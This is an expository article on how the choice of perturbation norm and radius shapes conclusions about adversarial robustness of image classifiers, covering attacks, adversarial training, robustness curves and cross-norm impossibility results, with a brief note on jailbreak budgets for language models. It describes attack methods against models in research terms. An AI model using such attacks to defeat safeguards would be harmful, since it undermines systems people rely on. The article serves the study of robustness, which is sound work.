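# How the definition of a small perturbation shapes conclusions about robustness

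## What a perturbation budget is and what it is meant to stand for

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. In 2013 researchers showed that they could make a neural network mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly by altering the pixel values so slightly that the picture looked the same. The altered copy is called an adversarial example, and the alteration is called a perturbation. A perturbation budget is a limit on how much an attacker may change. For small colour photographs, the usual budget lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, written as 8/255. Text and model weights have budgets too. An attacker might be allowed to add 20 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) to a request, or to train a model for 64 more steps after its developers tried to remove some knowledge from it.

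The budget is one part of a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, treat the threat model as part of the defence. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute, the latter because an attacker with no limits can replace the image with a different one.

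### From one altered picture to a score

An attack on a classifier f alters a photograph x, whose correct label is y, to produce a copy x′. The attack works if x′ stays within the budget and f gives it a label other than y. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) attacked AlexNet, a leading image network of the period. They chose a wrong label in advance and searched for the smallest change that would produce it. AlexNet labelled the altered images in the paper's randomly chosen examples "ostrich".

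To score a classifier, a tester repeats the exercise over a whole set of test images and asks about every copy that the budget permits. Those copies make up the allowed set. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still gets right across the entire set:

$$\text{robust accuracy}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x'\,:\,d(x_i,x')\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\left[f(x')=y_i\right]$$

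There are n test images, d measures the distance between two images, and the radius ε is the largest distance the attacker may move an image. The bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because of the minimum, an image counts as wrong if the classifier misclassifies any copy within ε of it.

The worst perturbation can lower accuracy far more than an average one. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits, and accuracy was still 51%. Perturbations they found by search were roughly a sixteenth as strong and reduced accuracy to zero.

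Using the formula requires choosing both a distance measure d and a radius ε. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) showed that changing ε alone can change which classifier has the lowest error. They compared four defended classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At a radius of 1/255, one classifier had the lowest error of the four, 38%. At 8/255 the same classifier had the highest, 92%, while another had 73%. Both radii are within the range that papers normally use. Of 22 conference papers that Risse and colleagues checked, 12 reported a single radius, and they knew of no stated reasons for the customary values.

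Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size, so testers estimate upper and lower limits. An attack searches the allowed perturbations for one that causes an error. It can miss some, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy. A certificate proves that no change within the budget alters the output on a given input, so the share of images with both a correct answer and a certificate is a lower limit. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, reports only the upper limit, on the grounds that it is usually much closer to the true value.

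The attack success rate counts the same events from the attacker's side, as the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wants. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects leaderboard figures in which the most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack at 8/255. The attack therefore succeeds on about 20% of the images the model originally classified correctly. Papers differ on whether images the model already gets wrong count as attempts, so two success rates may have different denominators.

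Adversarial training means training a model on the worst changes that an attack can find within a chosen budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

The inner step looks for the change δ in the allowed set S that makes the model's loss L (its measure of error) largest. The outer step adjusts the weights θ to reduce that loss. The inner step uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the picture slightly in the direction that raises the loss and moves it back into the allowed set if it falls outside. The budget applies both when training the model and when evaluating it.

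An adaptive attack is redesigned with knowledge of the particular defence. This matters because a defence can keep an attack from finding the bad copies without removing them. For instance, some defences distort the gradient, the slope information that most attacks follow, but an attacker who knows this can get the same information another way. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports that later tests exposed flaws in most of the new rule-of-thumb defences of the past decade, often using attacks that already existed when the defence came out.

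### Four meanings of "small"

The mathematics works for any d and any ε, so the reason for choosing a particular pair has to come from what the budget is supposed to represent. Researchers have intended it to represent at least four different things.

The most basic assumption behind a perturbation budget is that perturbations within it don't change the right answer. Szegedy and colleagues expected networks to withstand small perturbations because such a perturbation "cannot change the object category of an image". The formula depends on this assumption because it compares f(x′), the model's output on the perturbed image, with the label people gave the original image, and nobody checks whether that label still fits x′.

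A stricter meaning is that a person would not notice the change. If someone draws a moustache on a photograph of a cat, it is still a photograph of a cat, but anyone can see the moustache. The early papers tended to use the word "imperceptible" for both meanings.

The observer may also be a machine. Schwinn and colleagues write that a budget reflects practical limits, including the need to keep malicious changes undetected, and the detector can be a filter in front of the model. A filter and a person may not detect the same changes.

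Finally, a budget can stand for what the attacker is able to do or pay for. Mądry and colleagues say their set of allowed perturbations "formalizes the manipulative power of the adversary". In the next sentence, they say that for images they choose the set to capture perceptual similarity. The same set therefore has to represent both the attacker's power and perceptual similarity, which are separate properties.

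A norm budget limits the size of the change to an input, but not the computation used to find that change. Some researchers prefer it that way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues against artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, on the grounds that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Schwinn and colleagues would rather include computing effort in the description of the attacker, since real attackers have to pay for it.

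A printed sticker shows how much these meanings can differ. For *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues made one on an ordinary colour printer and put it on a table beside a banana. VGG16, a standard image network, labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before the sticker was added and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards. The sticker was garish, but it did not change the banana itself. Designing it required full access to several networks, but it only has to be designed once. Readers can print a copy from the paper's appendix and use it without knowing the scene or the lighting. Brown and colleagues add that many systems run without a person checking each input, in which case an attacker has little reason to hide the change. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) tests plainer black or white stickers, placed in the same position on every traffic sign.

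Nobody sees a faint change to every pixel, but making one exactly requires writing specific values into the file that the classifier reads. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, pointed out that all earlier work on neural networks had assumed this kind of access, which an attacker standing in front of a camera does not have. They also printed altered pictures and photographed them with a phone, and a large fraction were still mislabeled, so write access is not always necessary. Still, a budget of 8/255 per pixel excludes the sticker, which anyone can use, and allows a change that can be made exactly only with write access to the image file.

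The first meaning mostly does not apply to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that image researchers needed a limit because the right answer depends on the input: if someone replaces a cat with a dog and the model answers "dog", that is not an attack. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model answer a request it should refuse. Harmful output is unwelcome whatever the input was, so the attacker has no original to stay close to. If a test still allows only 20 added tokens, the justification has to be filters, cost or the tester's convenience.

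### How small norm-bounded changes became the standard

Attacks on classifiers predate all of these budgets. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a filter while leaving it readable. In security work, the application usually limited what an attacker could change. For example, altered malware still had to work as malware.

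Szegedy and colleagues came to the subject through a puzzle about how neural networks generalise. They searched for the smallest change, in straight-line distance, that produced a chosen wrong label, and reported its size. They did not use a budget in the present sense.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the problem round by fixing the size first and then doing as much damage as possible. They had a good reason for one particular size. A digital image often stores 8 bits per pixel value and discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no business reacting to changes below that precision. This led them to cap the largest change to any single value, a measure known as Linf. They also explained why such tiny changes add up. Suppose a linear classifier has n inputs and weights of average size m. Moving every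 input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels although no pixel has moved by more than ε. Their fast gradient sign method applies the same trick to a neural network in one step:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that a perturbation is small if it is too fine for the image format to record. This fits the ε of 0.007 in the paper's best-known demonstration, on a network for large photographs, but not the 0.25 it uses on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 for blank to 1 for ink. The paper justifies the larger value on the grounds that people can still read the digits. The radius therefore stands for the limit of recording precision in one case and for a change that leaves the right answer the same in the other.

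Mądry and colleagues then made the fixed Linf budget the training target. They reported more than 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, and concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach". RobustBench later set the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 for Linf and 0.5 for straight-line distance, taking both values from earlier papers. The best Linf score there is now 75.28%, according to Bunzel, and the average over 98 defended models is 53.44%. That is real progress, but the problem remains largely unsolved, as Rando and colleagues say.

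Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected to the whole framing in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They defined an adversarial example by intent, as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. This definition doesn't require the input to be a small change to an existing input, or a change at all. The paper records that Goodfellow, a co-author, and his colleagues had meant norm-bounded changes as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped its solution would generalise.

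### The argument from a high score to a robust system

Papers seldom write out in full the reasoning that takes a reader from a leaderboard figure to a belief about security. It needs something like this:

- Premise 1: every change within the budget leaves the right answer as it was.
- Premise 2: rankings and guarantees found under one budget hold under other reasonable budgets.
- Premise 3: the budget covers what real attackers can afford.
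- Conclusion: a system with a high score is robust.

Carlini and colleagues explicitly state premise 1 as the assumption behind the usual definition. If it is false for some image, a classifier that keeps the old label is counted as correct when it is wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues hoped that premise 2 would hold for their toy problem, but the reversal that Risse and colleagues found between 1/255 and 8/255 is evidence against a simple version of it. The phrase "manipulative power" implies premise 3.

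Premises 1 and 3 are also hard to satisfy together. Gilmer and colleagues took the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had held up well at its own radius of 0.3, and altered only background pixels. Each digit stayed legible, but accuracy fell to zero. A simpler attack, with no access to the network's weights, drew a random line across the image and typically needed six tries to find an error. A norm budget large enough to include the background changes would make premise 1 false, because those changes were so large, under every norm, that the budget would also allow images of other digits.

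Premise 3 also has a gap where the attacker changes nothing. In the standard test, the attacker starts from a randomly chosen picture. A real attacker can often submit ordinary pictures until the classifier misclassifies one, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Defended models tend to do worse against this attack than undefended ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's list misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, compared with 0.5% for the best undefended model. Differences in architecture explain part of that gap, but the defended models are still 7.59 percentage points less accurate on average than an undefended model with a roughly matched architecture.

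Many researchers claim much less than the conclusion above. They treat a budget as a controlled test in which failure is the informative result. Carlini and colleagues say that robustness within a norm budget does not imply robustness to realistic attackers, but that a model without the first "almost certainly" lacks the second. Croce and colleagues likewise call robustness within a norm budget necessary but not sufficient. Schwinn and colleagues add a practical reason for setting some limit. An attacker without one can usually get past any defence, so a test without one cannot distinguish good defences from bad.

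The modest reading drops premises 2 and 3 as grounds for trusting a high score. It keeps premise 1, since a wrong label within the budget is only a failure if the old label is still right. Failing the test shows that a model is unsafe in use only if a real attacker can make the change in question. Someone uploading an image file can do so, and the photographs of Kurakin and colleagues suggest that someone holding a printed picture up to a camera often can too, though with less control over what the classifier receives.

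## Counting a change to an image: L0, L1, L2 and Linf

The formula for robust accuracy leaves the distance measure open. For images, researchers nearly always take it from one family, the Lp norms. A CIFAR-10 photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers: 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. Subtracting the original list from the altered one gives a list of changes δ, and an Lp norm turns that list into a single number:

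$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1, the norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. With p = 2, it is straight-line length. As p grows, the largest change dominates more, and in the limit, Linf is the size of that change alone. L0 is the number of nonzero entries. It is usually called a norm, though it isn't strictly one, because doubling a change doesn't double the count. A tester using L0 also has to decide what to count. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) counts pixels, treating a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values has changed.

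Attacks under the four measures look different. A Linf attack can change every value by the full allowance, which covers the picture in faint grain. An L0 attack can change the pixels it picks by any amount, so it leaves a few visible specks of strong colour. Zhong and Liu compare these to broken pixels on an LED screen and stickers on a road sign. L1 and L2 attacks fall in between, and L1 attacks tend to put most of the change in fewer places. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026) ran attacks for values of p from 1 to 2 and measured how concentrated each perturbation was and how smoothly it varied across the picture. They found the best compromise between the two at p between 1.3 and 1.5, rather than at the usual choices of 1 and 2.

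There is no fixed exchange rate between the measures. Here are three changes to a CIFAR-10 image, each measured in all four ways:

| Change | Pixels changed (L0) | L1 | L2 | Linf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 1,024 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| 20 pixels go from black to white | 20 | 60 | 7.75 | 1 |
| One colour value moves by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Common test radii for CIFAR-10 are 20 pixels for L0, 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for Linf. The faint change to every value is within only the Linf radius, the 20 white pixels are within only the L0 radius, and the single half-strength change is within every radius except Linf.

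The largest single change is never bigger than the L2 length, which is never bigger than the L1 total. So a classifier that withstands every Linf change up to ε also withstands every L2 and L1 change up to the same ε. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, conclude that showing robustness under Linf is enough to show it under the other norms. This is correct but of little use at the radii people test. To cover an L2 radius of 0.5 this way, a classifier would have to withstand changes of 0.5 to every value at once, which is enough to turn any picture into a uniform grey.

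### The rule for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the effect of the norm can be worked out exactly. Such a classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers according to the sign of the total, w·x. To flip the answer, an attacker has to push the total to zero and a hair beyond, so the change must satisfy w·δ = −w·x. Hölder's inequality, a standard result, limits what a change of a given size can do: |w·δ| is at most ‖δ‖ₚ‖w‖_q whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. The smallest change that reaches the boundary is therefore

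$$\min\|\delta\|_p=\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The Lq norm is the dual of the Lp norm. L2 is its own dual, while L1 and Linf are duals of each other. Risse and colleagues prove the rule for every p ≥ 1 and give the change that achieves the minimum. Under Linf, every input changes by the same amount, each in the direction that harms the prediction. Under L1, only the input with the largest weight changes.

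Suppose two classifiers take inputs between −1 and 1 and give every feature a weight of 1. Classifier A reads a single feature, which has the value 1. Classifier B adds up 100 features with the value 0.2 each, so its total is 20.

| Smallest flipping change | Linf | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one feature of value 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: 100 features of value 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 20 | 17 |

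For B under Linf, the rule divides 20 by the sum of the weights, 100. Under L2 it divides 20 by the length of the weight vector, 10, and under L1 by the largest weight, 1. The inputs' range stops an attacker from moving one feature by 20, but because the weights are equal, spreading the change over several features takes the same total change. The rule does not cover L0, so that entry needs a direct count. Each feature can fall from 0.2 to −1, a drop of 1.2. Changing 16 features can lower the total by only 19.2, just short of 20, so the attacker needs 17.

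A is more robust under Linf, and B is more robust under L0, L1 and L2. B relies on many weak features. An Linf budget lets the attacker change all 100 of them by the full amount, while under the other budgets each additional feature the attacker changes uses up part of the total.

Göpfert and colleagues show that for any one linear classifier, changing the norm multiplies all the distances by the same constant, so the images keep their order from easiest to hardest to attack. The ranking of A and B reverses because this constant differs between them. Going from Linf to L1, it is 1 for A and 100 for B.

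When the boundary between classes is curved, points that are equally easy to attack under one norm may not be under another. Göpfert and colleagues give an example in which a parabola separates two classes and every data point lies at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from it. All the points can be pushed across the boundary at the same L2 radius, but under L1 and Linf the radius needed differs between points. In a neural network, then, the norm can affect which images are easiest to attack as well as which model does best.

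### The same reversal in trained networks

Zhong and Liu tested CIFAR-10 models against an attacker who could change any 20 pixels (about 2% of the image) to any colour. An undefended network fell from 93.9% accuracy to zero. A model trained against Linf changes of 8/255 fell from 92.4% to 5.9%, so its training helped very little. A model that Zhong and Liu had trained against pixel changes fell from 89.8% to 61.7%.

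The result is reversed under Linf. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images under several norms. At 8/255, the pixel-trained model scored 0.0%, while a model from the same training work as the Linf-trained one above scored 67.8%.

The pattern becomes very regular when models trained against L1 and L2 changes are added. This table shows the percentage of images still classified correctly. The 20-pixel scores come from Zhong and Liu, and the rest come from Scionis and colleagues.

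| Model trained against | 20 pixels | L1, radius 12 | L2, radius 0.5 | Linf, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes | 61.7 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| L1 changes | 16.8 | 51.7 | 62.2 | 35.7 |
| L2 changes | 7.2 | 43.6 | 77.1 | 44.0 |
| Linf changes | 5.9 | 10.4 | 70.3 | 67.8 |

A different model scores highest in each column, and it is always the one trained for that column. The networks differ in size, but size doesn't explain why the Linf-trained model does so badly under pixel changes, since a smaller Linf-trained network that Zhong and Liu tested kept only 5.3%.

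The match with classifiers A and B isn't perfect, since the pixel-trained model also does badly under L1 and L2. This is probably because these budgets let an attacker make small changes to many pixels instead of large changes to a few. An L1 budget of 12 is enough to change about 380 colour values by 8/255 each, and this model wasn't trained against faint, widespread changes. Some conflicts between norms are unavoidable, since researchers have proved that no classifier can do well under both Linf and L1 on certain kinds of data.

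A stronger attack has since lowered both pixel scores. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) reports that the Linf-trained model's score fell from 5.2% under the older attack to 3.1% on 1,000 test images, and the pixel-trained model's fell from 61.3% to 58.0% on 2,000. The pixel-trained model still scores higher. Its 58.0% is still only an upper limit, and there is good reason to think the true score is well below it.

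### Why the best attack also depends on the norm

Under Linf and L2, most strong attacks are versions of projected gradient descent, the search that adversarial training also uses. It works well partly because the allowed sets are convex, so any blend of two allowed changes is also allowed. The set of changes to at most 20 pixels is not convex, because if one change alters 20 pixels and another alters 20 different ones, the halfway blend alters 40. To get back within the limit, an attack has to discard half of them, which can undo most of the gradient step's progress.

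The gradient is also less informative here, because its predictions are good only for small changes, and a pixel that goes from black to white isn't making a small change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* puts a limit on the error. Let m be the margin, meaning the score of the right label minus the highest score of any wrong one, so that an attack succeeds when m drops below zero. If an attack changes pixel i by v, and gᵢ is the gradient at that pixel, then

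$$\left|\Delta m-g_i\cdot v\right|\le \lambda_i C/2$$

Here C is the number of colour channels and λᵢ measures how sharply the gradient can change as the pixel's value changes. Under Linf, an attack can shrink its steps until this kind of error is negligible, which isn't possible when the attack makes a full pixel change.

On nine publicly available defended CIFAR-10 models, the paper found a correlation of between 0.10 and 0.28 between the predicted and actual effects of changing one more pixel. On the two models trained against pixel changes, the correlation was negative, so the pixels predicted to work best tended to be poor choices.

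The attack in *Sparse-PGD* still relies on the gradient. It represents the perturbation as colour changes multiplied by an on/off mask. Each pixel has a continuous score, which the attack updates using the gradient, and the mask switches on the 20 pixels with the highest scores. If the mask has not changed for three steps and the attack has not succeeded, the attack resets the scores to random values.

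Sparse-RS, an earlier attack, doesn't use the gradient. It swaps some of the chosen pixels for random others, gives the new ones random extreme colours, and keeps the swap only if the model does worse. A simplified calculation in the November paper shows how much it matters to reject the other swaps. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are useful to the attacker, who may change 20 pixels and needs 10 of them to be useful. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every step succeeds at best about once in 70 million tries, while random swapping that keeps only helpful swaps needs about 300.

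Which attack is stronger depends on the model. Against the pixel-trained model, random search left 61.8% of images correctly classified, while the better version of Sparse-PGD, a gradient attack, left 81.7%. Against a large model trained for L2, Sparse-PGD was stronger, leaving 12.0% compared with 14.9% for random search. On ImageNet, whose larger photographs give an attack many more pixels to choose from, Sparse-PGD was stronger by almost ten percentage points on one model when 50 pixels could change.

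Relying on one attack can make a model look far more robust than it is. Zhong and Liu tested a model trained with an older gradient attack called PGD₀. Its accuracy was 61.1% against PGD₀ but only 4.5% against their full test, sparse-AutoAttack. That test runs two versions of Sparse-PGD followed by Sparse-RS, and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

The November attack combines the two approaches. It uses the gradient to propose which pixels to swap and what colours to give them, then keeps the swap only if the model's actual score gets worse. In 17 of 18 main tests it was within one point of sparse-AutoAttack or better, and in eight it was significantly stronger, with less than half the maximum computation. Without the check on the actual score, the attack failed on 9 to 29 percentage points more of the images.

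Even so, another result in *Sparse-PGD* suggests that these searches miss many successful attacks. Zhong and Liu also tested square patches, which they treat as a separate kind of attack. Two 3 × 3 patches cover at most 18 pixels, so they fit within the 20-pixel budget. An attack that can change any 20 pixels should therefore do at least as well as one limited to the patches. But the patches reduced the pixel-trained model's accuracy to 46.7%, while the free attack reduced it only to 61.7%.

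The true robust accuracy at 20 pixels therefore can't be higher than 46.7%. The discrepancy is far larger on a 100-class version of ImageNet, where Zhong and Liu's model kept 61.2% accuracy when any 200 pixels could change, but 10.0% against two 10 × 10 patches, which cover at most 200 pixels. Limiting the attack to patches presumably makes it more effective because there are far fewer places to search. The pixel-trained CIFAR-10 model probably still beats the Linf-trained one, whose accuracy was already close to zero, but the size of its lead is much less certain than the published scores suggest.

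### How the change is spread

An L1 budget has a different kind of gap. It limits the total change, and a total can consist of a few large changes or many small ones. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, an October study, kept the total fixed and added a cap c on the change to any single colour value:

$$\|\delta\|_1\le B,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le c$$

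The total B was 4 for the small CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet. Three L1 attacks were tested on six combinations of dataset and ordinary undefended model, for 18 settings in all. The cap selected in each setting was the tightest that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success, and it was never larger than 32/255. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success, while the largest single change fell by a median of 80%.

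The 97% partly reflects the selection rule, which guarantees at least 95%. The more informative result is that a fairly tight cap satisfied the rule in all 18 settings. On ImageNet, one attack on a standard network needed no single change larger than 4/255. The same L1 budget covers both this attack and the few bright dots that an L1 attack might bring to mind.

An attack has to apply the cap on perturbation size while it searches. One attack succeeded 3.8% of the time when Shirian and colleagues clipped its finished perturbations to 16/255, and 91.9% of the time when it searched within that cap from the start. A robustness score for clipped perturbations would mostly measure how much the clipping weakened the attack.

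Some attacks did better with a cap than without one. On a transformer model for ImageNet, one attack succeeded on 63.5% of images with no cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so a perfect attack could not do better with the cap. The uncapped search missed perturbations that would have worked. For the same reason, if an attack keeps 97% of its measured success under a cap, the best possible attack might keep a different share.

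Results were mixed for models with adversarial training. A model trained against L1 changes could still be attacked almost as well with a cap of 32/255. For two Linf-trained models, one of the L1 attacks lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested. That makes sense, since those models were trained on small changes to every value but not on larger ones. The other L1 attack still worked almost as well with a cap on the same models, so the result also depends on the attack.

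Zhong and Liu examined the same trade-off by limiting both where an attacker could change an image and how large the changes could be. They used an undefended network that classified 83% of unaltered images correctly. Changes of up to 8/255 inside a small circle of 208 pixels lowered its accuracy to 44.2%, and raising the limit to 64/255 lowered it to 8.8%. With a larger shape, a letter A covering 1,747 pixels, changes of up to 8/255 were enough to lower accuracy to 2.0%. An attacker who can change more pixels can use fainter changes, and a limit on only the area or only the size of the changes lets the attacker compensate by increasing the other.

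### The radius is a second choice

After choosing a norm, a tester must still choose the radius ε. Eilers and colleagues observe that researchers typically justify this choice by looking at a few altered pictures. For their comparison, they set ε separately for every model, dataset and norm, so that each attack cut accuracy to a third of its normal value. This is a sensible way to compare what attacks look like, but it can't rank models by robustness because it makes every model lose the same fraction of its accuracy.

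Which of two models is more robust can change as the radius grows, as it did between 1/255 and 8/255 for the models that Risse and colleagues tested. Suppose classifier C's boundary is very close to half of the data and very far from the other half, while classifier D's boundary is at a moderate distance from all of it. At a small radius, D is robust on every point and C on only half of them. At a larger radius, C is still robust on half and D on none. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of radii with no value in common, there are data and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every radius on the first list and the other at every radius on the second.

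Scionis and colleagues found more such reversals among trained networks when they recalculated a ranking of 20 CIFAR-10 models at ten L2 radii. Seventeen of the models moved by at least five places. A ranking at L2 radius 0.5 therefore needs further evidence before anyone applies it at 0.25 or 1.

The obvious remedy is to report the error at every radius. Göpfert and colleagues proposed doing this with a robustness curve, which plots a classifier's error against ε. Some papers plot accuracy instead. Where two classifiers' curves cross, their ranking changes. A curve can also reveal training aimed too narrowly at one radius. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for models trained to resist Linf changes of 0.1 on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, and both curves changed slope at about 0.1. They suggest that the training may have moved the decision boundaries just past the tested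 distance.

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013. This is faster than computing the accuracy curve one radius at a time, because the sizes of those changes give the whole curve. The accuracy at any ε is the share of images whose distance, the size of the change found, is greater than ε. These distances are upper limits, since a better search might find a smaller change, so more computation can only lower the curve. A quick test is therefore enough to reject a defence if it puts the defence's curve below a rival's thoroughly tested one at every radius.

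Scionis and colleagues also reduce each curve to one number. For each image, they find the model that needs the largest change before it fails, and they use those distances to draw the accuracy curve of an imaginary best model. A real model's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the imaginary one. Under Linf, the highest score is 87.7%. The model with that score ranks third at 8/255, where its accuracy is 66.7%, behind two models with 67.9% and 67.8%, so it must be more accurate than they are at some other radii.

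Whether that makes it the better model depends on which radii matter, which the area can't determine. The area gives every radius the same weight up to the point where the imaginary best model fails on every image, including radii so large that people might no longer give the picture its original label. Using the area therefore still involves an implicit choice about ε. The score also depends on which models are compared, since adding a very robust one raises the imaginary model's curve and can lower the other models' scores. Because all the attacks that Scionis and colleagues used follow gradients, a defence that hides its gradients could get a score that overstates its robustness.

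Each curve is drawn for a single norm, so a model's ranking can still depend on which norm is chosen. Ranked by area under the curve, the pixel-trained model is first of the 20 CIFAR-10 models under L0 but eighteenth under L1, L2 and Linf.

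## Whether robustness to one kind of change carries over to another

A model's rank clearly depends on the norm, but some of its robustness might still carry over from one norm to another. Premise 2 can be true only if at least some of it does.

### What follows from the norms alone

A change is never smaller in L2 than in Linf, or in L1 than in L2, but there is also a limit to how much larger it can be. For any change δ to a list of d numbers,

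$$\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_\infty,\qquad \|\delta\|_1\le\sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_2$$

Suppose a classifier withstands every change with an L2 length of up to r. If a change moves none of the input's d values by more than r/√d, its L2 length is at most r, so the classifier withstands it too. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.4, and an L2 guarantee of 0.5 implies an Linf guarantee of only 0.009, or about 2.3/255.

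This table gives the largest radii that follow in each direction when a classifier has a guarantee at one of the usual test radii:

| Guarantee | Implied for Linf | Implied for L2 | Implied for L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linf, 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| L2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L1, 12 | 1.0/255 | 0.22 | 12 |

A guarantee against one kind of change does not imply robustness to another kind at the radius usually tested for that kind. Having two guarantees hardly helps. A classifier with both the L1 and the Linf guarantee is certain to withstand L2 changes only up to 0.219, compared with 0.217 from the L1 guarantee alone.

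Robustness carries over much better for a linear classifier. If two changes both fail to flip its answer, every weighted average of them also fails, so robustness to L1 and Linf changes extends to all blends of the two. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, point out that these blends include every L2 change up to about 0.6, which is more than the usual 0.5. They conjectured that neural networks behave roughly the same way, since many are piecewise linear. To check, they trained networks with several pairs of L1 and Linf radii, chosen so that the linear argument gives the same L2 robustness for every pair, while the argument without blends gives radii from 0.13 to 0.44. The measured L2 curves were similar, as the linear argument implies.

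Trained networks are often more robust than the table guarantees. The Linf-trained model in the previous section did well at an L2 radius of 0.5, far beyond the 0.031 in the table, but did badly under L1. How much robustness carries over therefore varies greatly with the pair of norms.

### A problem where no classifier can resist both attacks

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) constructed a classification problem in which no classifier can be robust to both Linf and L1 changes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean yη, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

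If d = 10,000 and α = 3, then η = 0.03. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 300 or −300, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

The Linf attacker has a radius of 2η, or 0.06 here. That is enough to move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, after which the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. It is not enough to turn the strong feature from +1 into −1. The L1 attacker has a radius of 2, which is just enough to flip the strong feature. Using the same radius on the weak features instead would shift their sum by only 2.

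A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the Linf attack, and one that adds up the weak features resists the L1 attack. These classifiers are much like A and B in the previous section. The theorem covers every possible classifier, including nonlinear ones that use all the features.

The proof compares two cases. When an input's label is +1, the Linf attack leaves the strong feature pointing to +1 but makes the weak ones point to −1. When the label is −1, the L1 attack makes the strong feature point to +1 and leaves the weak ones pointing to −1. The two kinds of attacked input have exactly the same distribution but opposite correct labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

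Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 when the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1, and let b be the probability that it answers +1 in the reverse case. Its accuracy under the two attacks is

$$\text{acc}_\infty=\tfrac12(1+a-b),\qquad \text{acc}_1=\tfrac12(1+b-a)$$

These add up to 1 for any a and b, so the average error over the two attacks is at least 1/2. A classifier that always outputs +1 does equally well. Tramèr and Boneh extend the result to other pairs of dual norms.

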